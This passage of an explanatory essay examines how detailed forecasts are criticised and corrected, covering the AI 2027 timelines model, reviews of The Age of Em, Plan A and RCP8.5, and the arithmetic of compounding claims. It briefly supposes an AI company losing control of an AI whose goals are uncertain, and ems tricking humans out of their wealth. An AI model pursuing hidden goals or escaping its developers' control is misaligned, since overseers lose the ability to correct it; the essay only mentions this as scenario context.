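When *d* is less than 1, this total never exceeds *t*/(1 − *d*), however many doublings there are. With *t* = 4.5 and *d* = 0.9, the limit is 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months of progress at the 2024 pace. The limit doesn't depend on the starting horizon. Titotal pointed out that the curve would reach infinity on the same date even if today's AIs could only do tasks that take a person 15 nanoseconds. Nobody could have raised this objection if the claim had only been that AI is improving faster and faster.

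AI Futures Project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. It argued that the difficulty of doubling the horizon depends on how capable the AIs already are, so a much weaker AI would be much further back on the same curve. It also defended the infinite horizon. It measures a task by how long people take to do it, so an AI that does better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition, and the horizon has to grow faster than exponentially to get there in a finite time. Some of its critics had been thinking of a task's intrinsic difficulty, such as the number of steps it requires, and by that measure some tasks might always be too hard. Part of the apparent disagreement about the speed of AI progress was therefore about how to define the horizon.

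The authors admitted that their original argument for this kind of growth was underdeveloped and that one of its supporting points, in a footnote, was wrong, but they now thought they should have given it more than a 45 percent chance. Their reply deals fairly well with the nanoseconds but does much less to justify the figure of 10 percent. Lifland estimated from his own experience how much easier successive doublings should become, and got a *d* of about 0.93 by comparing hours with weeks and about 0.7 by comparing weeks with years. The authors kept a single value for the whole curve because they found no better function that was equally simple.

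Titotal also ran the model backwards to check it against the past, which exposed a clear mistake. The model includes a multiplier for how much AI speeds up AI research. Lifland set it at about 1.1 in 2025 and 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. For the halfway point, the code took the geometric mean of the two, √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.06. In earlier years the same rule gave multipliers below 1, which would mean that AI tools had once slowed researchers down. Lifland had meant to apply the rule only to the extra speed, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add 1. This gives √(0.1 × 7.5) + 1, or about 1.87, at the halfway point and keeps the multiplier from falling below 1 in any year.

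Correcting the mistake pushed the model's median date for a superhuman coder back by nine months. Another reader, Peter Johnson, had found further problems. After the authors addressed these too and made a few improvements of their own, the median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 percent. The authors paid titotal and Johnson $500 each.

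They made other concessions. A curve on their website, which Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander had compared with new test results, had not come from the model. They agreed that they should have used a real run of the model or labelled the curve more clearly, and long after the critique they found an error in the curve's code. They also agreed that one section of the model's more complex version served little purpose, and left it out of their next model. Titotal also had to correct a mistaken claim that the write-up omitted a parameter.

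The authors rejected titotal's larger conclusion, that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model that lacks both a strong theory and a good fit to past data. They answered that people can't avoid relying on some guess about AI. Someone who goes to law school, for example, is betting that lawyers will still have work for long enough to repay the cost. The authors thought a flawed model combined with intuition was better than intuition alone. Titotal's specific findings could not settle this disagreement. Both sides could agree on what the code did and what its author had intended, but they had no shared standard for how far to trust a model of something that has never happened.

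Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that the way to get critiques this thoughtful is to post the wrong answer at length on the internet and then listen. AI Futures Project listened, but the corrections changed the model much more than the published scenario, in which the superhuman coder still arrives in March 2027. Lifland told Filan that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, and that the timelines forecast was mainly meant to explain the authors' reasoning.

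Other critics disputed the story itself. *AI 2027* gives its invented company, OpenBrain, a lead of several months over its rivals. *Thoughts on AI 2027* calls this very wrong, because the leading companies are close together and researchers take ideas with them when they change employers. The objection matters because the pressure to stay ahead drives much of the plot. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained thought *AI 2027* underestimated both China's chance of catching up and how angry the public would be about AIs that can hack on their own. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027 media reactions criticism* promises a fuller case for the American lead and stands by the scenario's portrayal of the public. A specific claim is just as useful when its author defends it, because readers can compare two arguments about the same point.

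### Reviews of *The Age of Em*

Scott Alexander and Seth Baum, who wrote two of the most substantial reviews, did little of the checking that Hanson had hoped experts would do. They mostly disputed his premises and whether the future he described would be a good one.

Baum (2017), in *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, corrected one detail. Hanson claims that ems will gain economically from crowding into cities, citing a popular article about the size of Amazon's data centres. Baum accepts that the data centres are large and that em cities may be large for similar reasons, but the size of one doesn't show the size of the other. Baum also thought the book's discussion of prediction markets, where people bet on future events, was mainly an argument for using them today. Hanson has promoted these markets for years.

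Baum's weightier objections are about what happens to humans. Hanson expects people who own part of the em economy to stay rich. Baum thinks ems would be so much more capable than humans, and so keen on profit, that they would find a way to trick or threaten humans out of their wealth. He also rejects Hanson's suggestion that governments might subsidise the technology to bring the em era sooner, which he calls "tenuous at best and quite possibly dangerous". A reader could raise both objections after reading a one-page summary of the scenario, without the details about pipes or spurs.

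Alexander reviewed the book in 2016, nine years before he helped write *AI 2027*, and followed up two of Hanson's references. Hanson had cited the engineer John Watkins's 1900 predictions for the next century as evidence that people can foresee the distant future. Alexander counted 28 predictions and judged only eight even somewhat correct. Hanson had also argued that extra money would not speed up AI research much, because research progress usually grows much less than funding. His source was a study of government spending and crop yields.

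The second reference supports the premise that ems will arrive before AI can do all human work. Alexander attacked this premise, objecting that Hanson preferred his own informal conversations with AI researchers to published surveys, which gave much earlier dates for such AI. He also objected that Hanson relied on a few enthusiastic futurists to judge the progress of brain emulation.

Alexander, a psychiatrist, came closest to what Hanson had wanted when writing about drugs. He pointed out that even a small adjustment of the kind Hanson allows, no more sophisticated than a present-day stimulant, could change a great deal. An em has no body for the drug to harm. An employer could apply the effect to only some parts of the brain, and could go back to a saved copy if something went wrong. Alexander expected ems to be unable to let their minds wander at work. If he is right, Hanson can't use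 studies of undrugged humans to estimate how quickly ems tire, and his estimate of hour-long jobs loses some of its support. Hanson's chapters on friendship and love would be weakened more, because Alexander expected employers to suppress other human desires as well.

Alexander also feared that such ems' lives would have nothing left that he valued, while Hanson thought the ems could be content. They disagreed about what makes a life good, and more detail about em society would not necessarily bring them closer to agreement.

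A decade after Hanson's book, Binder made the calculation that best fits Hanson's hope, an estimate of how fast a whole industrial economy could double. Hanson had published both his one-month doubling time and how he derived it from machine shops, so others could see which step needed more work. Caplan had rejected the same figure in 2016, but mostly by listing likely bottlenecks.

### Which errors matter

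A scenario with hundreds of claims will contain mistakes, however careful its author is. If each of 300 independent claims had a 99 percent chance of being right, there would still be about a 95 percent chance that at least one was wrong. A critic who finds an error learns little about the rest of the scenario until he works out which other claims depend on it.

Leaving out improbable events would give critics less to object to, but it would make a scenario less realistic. Lifland asked Filan to imagine that some extraordinary event has a 3 percent chance of happening each month. The most likely story for any given month leaves it out, but over two years it is slightly more likely than not to happen at least once. A realistic scenario therefore needs some strange events, even though the particular ones an author picks will probably be wrong. Lifland thought that *AI 2027* might have had too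 few of them, but he knew that each one would have given critics more to object to.

Debates also drift towards details that hardly matter. In its reply to titotal, AI Futures Project discussed whether the AI researcher Gary Marcus had received the whole draft of *AI 2027* or only part of it, and noted that a dot on a graph belonged at 15 minutes instead of 30. Neither point affects when anyone will build a superhuman coder. The year in the title took up more of the discussion than Lifland had expected.

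Other details that look just as small matter a great deal. In the caption of the same graph, each doubling gets 15 percent easier, but in the model it gets 10 percent easier. The authors later described the larger figure as a crude allowance for AI's help with research. In the formula for the horizon, changing 10 percent to 15 percent brings the limit forward from 45 months to 30. Changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to an hour looks like a much bigger correction, but it doesn't move the limit.

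Someone has to examine the model closely to find this out, and few people have the skill and the time. In *The practical value of flawed models*, another reader describes looking briefly at the published code. This reader distrusted the faster-than-exponential curve enough to switch it off, but didn't fully realize how odd it was and missed many of the other problems titotal found. Hundreds of people reviewed drafts of *AI 2027* before publication, but the mistake in the multiplier still got through. Lifland thought almost none of the reviewers had looked at the write-up of the timelines model.

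### Making correction easier

Footnotes make checking easier, because a critic can look up a source without repeating the author's research. Alexander and Baum both used Hanson's references in this way. *AI 2027 misrepresents scientific reports* likewise checks the sources for a passage in *AI 2027* about a method by which AIs improve themselves, and alleges that the scenario repeatedly misdescribes the papers it cites. Labels help less with hurried readers. Journalists attributed the numbers on one of AI Futures Project's graphs to Kokotajlo, even though they were labeled as Lifland's in the text beside it. AI Futures Project eventually gave up and displayed Kokotajlo's numbers as well.

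The research supplements made correction possible, since titotal could not have found the mistake in the multiplier without the code. But they also made it harder to see what the story depended on. Titotal worried that casual readers would take all the data and graphs as a sign of rigour. The authors denied that they had overclaimed, but added a statement that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment. They also started their next model's simulation in 2012, so that anyone could compare its early years with what happened, and planned a web page where readers could change the settings. Both changes should make the new model easier to check.

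Authors can also say which parts of a scenario they would defend. AI Futures Project runs a four-hour exercise in which 8 to 14 people play out the arrival of advanced AI. The story starts in April 2027, which AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes as the last point in the scenario that feels anything like a robust prediction. For *AI 2040*, the authors asked a consultant who had criticised their drafts to publish the remaining objections when the scenario came out. The day after the release, AI Futures Project posted suggestions for further work. Readers could start with problems the authors already knew about.

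*AI 2027* offered bounties of $100 for finding an error and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. It also offered at least $250 for changing the authors' minds about an important forecast, enough that they would have written the scenario substantially differently. People found errors, including two sets that the authors valued at $500 each. Good alternative scenarios were harder to get. Titotal entered one called "Slopworld", but said it was not a forecast. Lifland told Filan that the alternatives people submitted were less exciting than he had hoped, and that few people had built anything good on *AI 2027* despite the attention it received.

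## Using the baseline to work out other cases

Someone who expects governments to limit the copying of ems can still use much of *The Age of Em*. In Hanson's scenario, owners keep making copies until an em's wage barely covers the cost of running it. Suppose instead that governments enforce a cap at a quarter of that number. To have something to calculate with, suppose also that the wage employers will pay falls with the square root of the number of ems. If *c* is the cost of running an em and *N*₀ is the number of ems without a cap, then *N* ems each earn

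*w* = *c*√(*N*₀/*N*).

With a quarter as many ems, the wage is twice the running cost.

Some of Hanson's other predictions then change too. Ems could cover their costs by working half the time. His theory that poverty brings back conservative values would apply less strongly. If every copy needs a licence, employers would also make fewer spurs, the copies that do one short job and then end. But light would take as long as before to cross a city, so fast ems would still have to live close together to meet without delays. Defenders say that a detailed scenario saves work because only some of its predictions have to be reworked for a new case.

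Economists call this kind of comparison *comparative statics*. They compare two settled states that differ in one condition, such as a coffee market before a tax and after everyone has adjusted to it, and ignore the path between them. The method suits Hanson's scenario, which leaves out the transition. It suits a dated story like *AI 2027* less well, because changing one year may require rewriting every later year.

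A computer model can do some of this tracing. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an economic model that takes a few assumptions, such as the share of tasks that AI affects and how widely people use it, and calculates paths for wages, growth and unemployment up to 2030. The paths have no probabilities attached, because the model is meant only for comparing the consequences of different assumptions.

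Readers of a book have to work out for themselves which predictions change, and they can disagree badly about it, as Hanson and his fellow economist Bryan Caplan did in 2016.

### Caplan's changed premise

Caplan had asked why employers wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" people they could find. He also expected humans to own the copies. In a later post, Caplan (2016) predicted that a large majority of ems would in effect be slaves with little human personality. He argued that most people would feel no more sympathy for ems than for other non-humans, so the law wouldn't protect them. The first owners would decide out of self-interest whom to copy and how to treat the copies.

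Caplan's argument that slavery would be profitable depends on owners knowing how much a slave can do. An owner who doesn't know may set an impossible quota and then punish people for missing it. In a reply to Hanson, also titled *The Age of Em*, Caplan pointed out that a threat to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output would require killing 90 percent of the workforce. But an em's owner could make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death incentives, see how much they achieved, and hold every other copy to that standard.

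Hanson answered that the most productive people today are nothing like robots, and that research on motivation finds threats of pain useful only for routine physical work. Caplan replied that this research covers workers who are free to quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists produced a bomb quickly without that freedom. Hanson then read up on the economics of slavery and posted a summary. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, the economist Bradley Hansen (2016) wrote that some of the summary's statements were wrong and others were open to dispute.

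Hanson and Caplan could ask how much of the book depends on this dispute without settling it. Hanson had asked Caplan to rank Hanson's accuracy against that of other academics. Caplan answered that the entire analysis depends on which people get copied, and that there is no standard academic theory of that. He said that if he was right about robot-like slaves, at least 90 percent of Hanson's details were wrong.

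Hanson, in *My Questions For Bryan*, could not see how most of the details depended on personality. He listed some that he thought would survive:

- Ems are easy to copy, which pushes wages down and growth up.
- The faster an em runs, the longer its useful career before it has to retire.
- Traffic congestion sets the size of cities.
- Delays in virtual reality depend on how fast the ems' minds run.
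- Employers often use spurs that work for a few hours and then end or retire.
- Training is cheaper because employers can train a few ems and copy them many times.

Most of this list still holds. A docile em reacts no faster than a stubborn one, so distance still limits where it can meet others. Employers can copy a trained em whatever its temperament, and a docile em might object less to ending after an afternoon's work. The wage prediction needs rewording because slaves aren't paid, but competition between owners would still push the price of an hour's em labour down towards the cost of the hardware. Caplan rejected the prediction of rapid growth, but mainly because of bottlenecks, which would exist whatever the ems were like.

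Hanson picked these examples himself, though, and they come mostly from economics and physics. The book also has chapters on friendship, love and identity, where personality matters much more.

### Five random pages

Hanson challenged Caplan to check five pages chosen at random. Caplan limited the draw to the chapters on economics, organization and sociology, and a random number generator gave him pages 189, 216, 241, 304 and 336. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan quoted 23 passages from these pages and commented on each.

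He accepted four passages and called three more "very vague, but ok". One of these three says only that larger em cities could allow great increases in social complexity. He felt he couldn't judge one passage without reading more of the book, and he disputed the other fifteen. In ten of those disputes, he appealed to robot-like ems or to human ownership and control. His other five objections would stand even if he accepted Hanson's view of who gets copied and who owns them. For example, he asked why computer viruses wouldn't plague ems as germs plague people, and why virtual beings would need to live near each other.

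| Page | Accepted | Too vague | Not judged | Disputed because of the changed premise | Disputed for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 189 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 216 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 241 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 304 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 336 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 5 |

Caplan wrote that he didn't quite know how to score the exercise, but he had found more to agree with than his first estimate allowed and was now more inclined to call Hanson 80 percent wrong. He thought his own premise, that ems would be robot-like, even strengthened two of the passages he accepted. In one, Hanson writes that the em economy would replace inefficient arrangements more aggressively, which Caplan thought such ems would make easier.

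The other prediction is that humans could live comfortably in retirement on their investments. Caplan had earlier argued that Hanson's own premises made this unlikely, because ems experience thousands of years in one human year, so many generations would have a chance to seize humans' wealth. If each generation had a 0.5 percent chance of doing so, and a hundred generations passed in a year, the chance of a seizure that year would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 40 percent. Docile ems wouldn't try, so changing the premises to make ems docile would support the prediction.

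Caplan did not explain how he got to 80 percent. Leaving out the three vague passages and the one he couldn't judge gives 15 disputed out of 19, or 79 percent. Hanson, in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, counted the vague passages as successes. He set aside the unjudged passage, a quarrel about the word "participate", and two passages that he thought Caplan had misread. That left 12 disputed out of 19, or 63 percent. Hanson attributed half of those 12 to robot-like ems, and without those six he would be wrong in just under a third of cases.

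These percentages count every objection Caplan had, including those that did not come from his changed premise. Going by his own comments, 10 of the 22 passages he judged, or 45 percent, fail because of that premise. That is half of what he first claimed, but far too many for Hanson to say that docility hardly matters.

Even the 45 percent is a rough figure. Neighbouring passages tend to share a subject, so 23 passages from five pages are much weaker evidence than 23 drawn separately from the whole book. Four of the ten failures come from page 304, which is about how ems see themselves. Without that page, the share drops to 6 of 17, or 35 percent. Caplan also left out the chapters on physics, where personality should matter least, so the share for the whole book is probably lower.

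Caplan had also chosen which passages to quote. Hanson counted about 35 claims in them but didn't know how Caplan had selected the passages. Caplan was both the critic and the judge, so the test measured how much of the book he thought his premise would overturn. It could not show whether employers would copy docile people, or what those copies would do. Still, the two men narrowed their disagreement from a whole book to particular sentences, and other economists could have continued it from there.

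### Changing several premises at once

Caplan changed two premises, who gets copied and who owns the copies. The two are separate because employers could hire free ems who are docile, or own lively ems who hate their work. He kept most of Hanson's other premises, and at least two of them fit badly with his changes.

One is the speed of ems. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, imagined an owner who checks on the workers once a day. An em that runs a thousand times faster than a human experiences almost three years between checks. McCluskey compared such ems to sailors on the longest voyages of a few centuries ago, a kind of work where slavery did not do well. Managers who ran even faster might work for millennia between checks. He expected a firm under close human control to lose to one whose em managers could make their own decisions, or to one that ems had started.

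Hanson also argues that the first brain scans would destroy the original. So either the first people scanned would have to expect good treatment as ems, or someone would have to kill them against their will. An employer would struggle to find volunteers if it planned to enslave them as ems. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson complained that he had pointed this out repeatedly.

Other changes to the baseline would make Caplan's prediction of slavery more plausible. If the economy doubled every year, as in Binder, instead of every month, as in Hanson, ems would need to run only about a hundred times faster than humans. A daily check would then come every hundred days of the em's life, about as often as a company reports to its shareholders. If growth were as slow as Caplan expects, ems could run slower still. His doubts about growth therefore support his prediction of slavery, and vice versa,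 although he argued for them separately.

Two changes *interact* when the effect of one depends on the other. Their combined effect then differs from the sum of their separate effects. At Anna's garden party, twenty extra guests cause no trouble on a dry afternoon. Rain alone leaves fifty of her eighty guests with nowhere to stand, since the living room holds thirty. Adding the two effects gives fifty, but if it rains and the extra guests come, seventy people have nowhere to stand.

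Six premises, each of which can be kept or changed in one way, give six single changes, fifteen pairs of changes, and 64 versions in total, including the baseline. That is too many to write out in detail. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), starts from six critical uncertainties about AI and combines them into only five stories. GO-Science used research and expert judgement to choose combinations that were coherent and contrasted with one another. This is a reasonable way to find interesting cases, but it leaves most of the interactions unexplored.

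A baseline makes it easy to change one premise and work out what follows, but the result is most reliable when the change is small or affects only one part of the scenario. After a large change, the author needs to go back through the other premises and check whether each one still makes sense.

### Testing a policy

A policy is also a change to a baseline. GO-Science's five stories leave out any action by the British government so that officials can add a policy and work out its effects. In October 2025, AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommended a more demanding version, in which anyone with a proposal tries to write a plausible, detailed story where it makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next. The writer should also check whether every government and company in the story has already done what best serves its interests. If one has missed an opportunity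 to do so, the proposal may work only because of that.

One example puts a liability law into the world of *AI 2027*. The leading company, OpenBrain, doesn't know whether its best AI shares its goals, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. OpenBrain may lose control of the AI if it carries on, but it loses its lead if it stops. The law may have prevented some risky products earlier, but it helps little with this choice.

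A supporter of liability could answer that the law is meant for a different danger, such as criminals misusing AI. AI Futures Project accepts this reply. It advises people with modest proposals to look for a scenario in which the proposal does matter, then ask how likely that scenario is and how much they had to change their usual expectations about the future to reach it. Failing the test in one baseline therefore does not rule out a policy, but its supporters do have to specify which future they have in mind.

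The team also caught a mistake in its own plan, which was for the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had a superhuman coder, an AI that programs better than a company's best engineers. While writing the scene, the team realised that neither country would have a good way to check whether the other was cheating, because much of the necessary technology did not exist yet. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and changed their priorities for policy today.

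The team had already decided it wanted an agreement. Writing the scene showed them what had to come first, which they might have missed in a list of recommendations. But the method can't show that the crash programme would succeed. AI Futures Project treats a plausible story as a minimum requirement, like the blueprint a builder has to submit with a bid. One reader of the post doubted the rule about interests, because leaders sometimes act out of pride or on a whim.

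The full scenario appeared on 9 July 2026 as *AI 2040: Plan A*. In it, Kokotajlo and colleagues recommend a plan and predict what would happen if it were adopted. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander explains that the American government makes only good choices in the story, while other countries behave as they naturally would and may try to thwart it. He estimates that the technology for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to prepare. Kokotajlo had told him that the plan was meant as a minimum standard. When a politician proposes something else, people can ask whether it would lead to an outcome as good.

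Under Plan A, governments pause improvements in AI software from about 2030 while companies keep building data centres. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, soon explored a variation in which this deal breaks down. The danger is an *intelligence explosion*, in which AIs improve AI software faster and faster. Computing power in the scenario grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and Davidson assumes that each tenfold increase makes the explosion about five times faster. A breakdown in 2033 would then make it about 25 times faster (5²). A breakdown in 2040 would make it about 600 times faster (5⁴), so an explosion that would have taken a year would take less than a day.

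Davidson therefore swaps the two halves of the plan. Governments would stop the growth of computing power and let software improve slowly. A breakdown would then be less dangerous, but software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do, and companies might have to use AIs whose reasoning people can't read. He isn't sure which version is safer, but leans towards starting with his own because it is easier to reverse. Governments can allow more data centres later, but few would agree to destroy the ones they already had.

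Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, had asked for this kind of work the day after the scenario came out. He suggested a version that limits computing power, citing Davidson's criticism, and welcomed scenarios that vary any of the plan's listed assumptions. He also gave the team's estimate that a tenfold cut in computing power would slow the explosion by a factor of six, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8. If the same range applies to increases, four tenfold increases would speed it up by between 150 and about 4,100 times. What took a year would then take between about two hours and two and a half days, so Davidson's worry doesn't depend on his choice of five.

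Davidson could do this in a short post because Plan A already had dates, quantities and rules for him to change. Most people will use the scenario much more loosely. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi expected that most people who discuss it would never read it and would reduce it to a few sentences. A summary that short can easily lose the scenario's conditions and caveats.

### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

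RCP8.5 is one of a set of greenhouse gas scenarios that climate modellers have used since about 2011. The number refers to the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. Modellers designed the scenario as a case with high emissions, but scientific and popular writers widely described it as "business as usual" (Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium, 2021), which sounds like the future that people will get if they change nothing.

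In *Emissions*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) asked their fellow climate researchers to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome, and argued that more realistic baselines make for better policy. A policy that would hold warming to 2°C prevents one degree of warming against a 3°C baseline but three degrees against a 5°C baseline, so it looks three times as effective against the higher baseline.

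Other scientists were less impressed. Michael Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, noted that an opinion piece in the *Wall Street Journal* had relied on an earlier article by Hausfather to play down the need for rapid emissions cuts. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was willing to drop the phrase "business as usual" but did not think the issue was very substantive.

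Later that year, Schwalm and colleagues defended the scenario itself in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020). They found that its total emissions were within 1 percent of the historical total, and that it was the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies. They also considered its emissions in 2100 highly plausible. The match with the past is little evidence for that last claim, because pathways that start close together can end far apart. By 2100, coal use in RCP8.5 is roughly five times what it was at the start. A city planner studying flooding in 2045 might reasonably use the scenario even if coal use never rises that much.

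The IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, replaced the original pathways in its next report with a broadly comparable set, so researchers were still using a very high case in 2025. Hausfather (2026) explains in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* that modelling groups run a coordinated set of simulations every few years. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (2026) sets out the scenarios for the latest round. The high ones explore extreme risks, the medium ones start from current policy, and the low ones follow international agreements. Cockerill (2026) reported in *Scientists Rule Out a Worst-Case Climate Scenario* that scientists had dropped the old worst case as "implausible" by June 2026.

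Dropping RCP8.5 did not refute the simulations that used it. A model's estimate of how much the oceans would rise at a certain level of greenhouse gases doesn't depend on anyone expecting that level to occur. But people who had taken RCP8.5 for a forecast could easily think that climate science had been wrong. In May President Trump wished the scenario "good riddance" in posts on social media. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, called the posts' claims about the scenario and the IPCC false.

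People may still be confusing scenarios with forecasts. In September, Hausfather and a journalist wrote in the *New York Times* about a new round of "forecasts" from climate scientists, even though Hausfather had spent years warning people not to read a scenario as a forecast. Roger Pielke (2026), in *Fool Us Once*, objected that these were scenarios and that no such forecasts existed. He blamed the long misuse of RCP8.5 on people's failure to correct small mistakes early, and feared that the new high scenario would take its place. He also called the article a Trojan horse, but a poor choice of word is weak evidence for that.

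## How error compounds across many claims

The probability that a detailed scenario comes true as a whole is close to zero, and nearly every detail the author adds lowers it further. People who mistake the scenario for a forecast ask about this probability, and critics can show that it is low without knowing anything about ems or AI.

Call the claims in a scenario A₁, A₂ and so on up to Aₙ. The probability that they are all true is

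P(A₁ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁ and … and Aₙ₋₁).

This is the *chain rule*. The vertical bar means "given that", so each claim gets the probability it would have if all the claims before it were true. No probability is greater than 1, so adding a claim lowers the product, or leaves it unchanged if the earlier claims make the new one certain.

Claims are *independent* if learning that some are true doesn't change the probability of the others. The chain rule then reduces to multiplying the claims' individual probabilities. If twenty independent claims each have a 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 12 percent (0.9²⁰). For a hundred such claims, it is about 0.003 percent, or 1 in 38,000.

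Kokotajlo acknowledged to Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that a full story is much less likely to be true than a few targeted claims, and that anyone who writes one will get a lot of things wrong. He still thought such a story worth writing, alongside ordinary forecasting.

### How many claims come true

A scenario can be almost certain to contain mistakes and still be mostly right. The expected number of true claims is the sum of their probabilities, so a hundred claims at 90 percent each should give 90 true ones on average. This holds whether or not the claims are independent.

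Suppose someone makes ten claims, each with a 90 percent chance of being true. The claims might concern ten unrelated subjects. They might be ten ways of saying the same thing, so that they are all true or all false. Or each might be a prediction that a different horse will lose a race between ten evenly matched horses, so that exactly one claim is always false.

| Relation between the ten claims | Chance that all ten are true | Average number true |
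|---|---|---|
| Independent | 35% | 9 |
| All true or all false together | 90% | 9 |
| Exactly one always false | 0% | 9 |

Someone who looks up one page of a reference book cares about how accurate the book is on average. If Anna's shopping list for a garden party has twenty quantities, each with a 90 percent chance of being about right, she will probably get at least one wrong. But she should expect only about two mistakes, and running short of lemons won't ruin the party.

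The same sum can show that an author's probabilities are too high. Kokotajlo's *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* lists things that might happen before AI reaches human level. He and Asya Bergal added a button that generates a random future from the probabilities a user assigns to these possibilities. Kokotajlo once decided that his probabilities were too high because the futures they produced were too crazy. Each probability may have looked reasonable alone, but together they implied too many strange events.

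### When the claims share a premise

Suppose a book makes a hundred claims about a future that has a 10 percent chance of happening. If its main premise holds, each claim has a 70 percent chance of being true. If the premise fails, each has a 20 percent chance, because some things would happen anyway. The expected number of true claims is 70 if the premise holds, and overall it is

0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 20 = 25.

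The actual number will usually be near 20 and sometimes near 70, but almost never between 35 and 55. With a hundred independent claims at 25 percent each, the total would instead nearly always fall between about 15 and 35, and 70 would be practically impossible.

The claims fail together because the author derived them all from the same premise. If nobody ever makes cheap ems, Hanson's claims about em cities, spurs and wages are all wrong as forecasts, however well he reasoned about each.

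A longer book does not reduce this risk. If the claims were independent, the share that comes true would get closer to the average as the author added more. But when they share a premise, either about 70 percent or about 20 percent come true, depending on whether the premise holds, even if there are ten thousand claims.

This is easy to miss when comparing claims two at a time. In the example, the correlation between any two claims is only 0.12, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that they always agree. Across a hundred claims, this weak correlation makes the typical deviation from the average more than three times as large, even though a reader who checked a few pairs might reasonably call the claims unrelated.

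In a story written year by year, one wrong prediction can also make later ones wrong. For example, in *What 2026 looks like*, AI propaganda splits the internet. Kokotajlo told Collier that there had been less propaganda than he feared, and the split did not happen as he described it. He thought he had probably been wrong about this whole part of the story. His predictions about AI assistants, which did not depend on it, did much better.

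### Multiplying uncertain numbers

Many claims in a scenario are quantities, which can be slightly or wildly wrong. An estimate of a city's em population might multiply the city's area, its height, the share of its volume that holds hardware, and several other numbers. Suppose there are ten such numbers, each uncertain by a factor of two, meaning the true value probably lies between half and twice the estimate.

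If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, because some estimates will be too high and others too low. Measured in doublings, independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Ten errors of one doubling each combine to √10, or about 3.2 doublings, so the product of the ten estimates is uncertain by a factor of about nine.

If all the errors go the same way, none cancel, and ten doublings make a factor of 1,024. This could happen if an enthusiastic author chose the higher plausible value every time, or if all ten estimates came from the same mistaken theory. The error in most real chains is probably a factor between 9 and 1,024, but nobody can say where in that range without knowing how the author made the estimates.

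How much an error matters depends on how the estimate is used. If an em city holds a ninth as many ems as expected, it may still be extremely crowded. But an error in Hanson's one-month doubling time carries over almost fully to his estimates of how fast ems run and how far apart they can be and still meet.

These calculations also assume that the author has multiplied the right factors. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates distinguishes uncertainty about a model's input values from uncertainty about its structure. World3's lack of prices was a structural problem.

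### Hanson's own odds

Hanson's book puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand, as Fitch noted when interviewing him. One in a thousand is high for a book with hundreds of claims, but it is only an upper limit.

Hanson also expected the book to "usefully inform" at least 30 percent of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and at least 10 percent without assuming them.

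The two figures together show how much Hanson expected from the book in a world without ems. Let *p* be the probability that his premises hold, and *u* the share of situations that the book informs if they don't. Taking both of his minimums as exact,

0.3*p* + *u*(1 − *p*) = 0.1.

If *p* is one third, *u* is zero, so the book can be useless in a world without ems. If *p* is 10 percent, the book has to inform about 8 percent of situations in such a world. If *p* is 1 percent, it has to inform nearly 10 percent of them, and almost all of its expected usefulness comes from futures it does not describe.

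In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview with the science journalist John Horgan, Hanson said that if the future deserves a hundred books about different scenarios, then every scenario with at least a 1 percent chance deserves one. He thought the em scenario met this standard, which was enough to justify writing the book. The same reasoning might lead someone to complain when one scenario gets too much attention, and according to AI Impacts, Hanson thought that far too large a share of the people thinking seriously about the future were occupied with AI risk.

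This rule is consistent with his odds of less than one in a thousand, because the 1 percent applies to a broad scenario in which cheap ems take over most work, and the smaller figure applies to all his claims about it together. But someone could split the em scenario into versions with fast growth, slow growth, free ems and enslaved ems until none of them reached 1 percent, so the rule works only if people agree in advance how broad a scenario should be.

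"Usefully informed" is harder to define. A wrong prediction may be useful if it prompts someone to check something important, and a correct one may be useless if everyone already expected it, as with Hanson's prediction that ems will swear. The 30 percent could also mean either a share of the situations within one em world or the chance that the whole analysis will turn out to be useful. Researchers could measure a share by sampling situations, but they could hardly refute a 30 percent chance, since only one future will happen.

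A fair test would start with a list of situations chosen without looking at the book. One group would make predictions or decisions about them after reading the book, and a similar group would do so without reading it. The researchers would also need to decide in advance how much better the readers must do for the book to count as useful. They could test the 30 percent figure only in a world with ems, but they could try something like the 10 percent test in any future. Hanson specified none of this. His figures show that he expected the book to be no help in most situations, but nobody can yet score them as forecasts.

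### The multiple-stage fallacy

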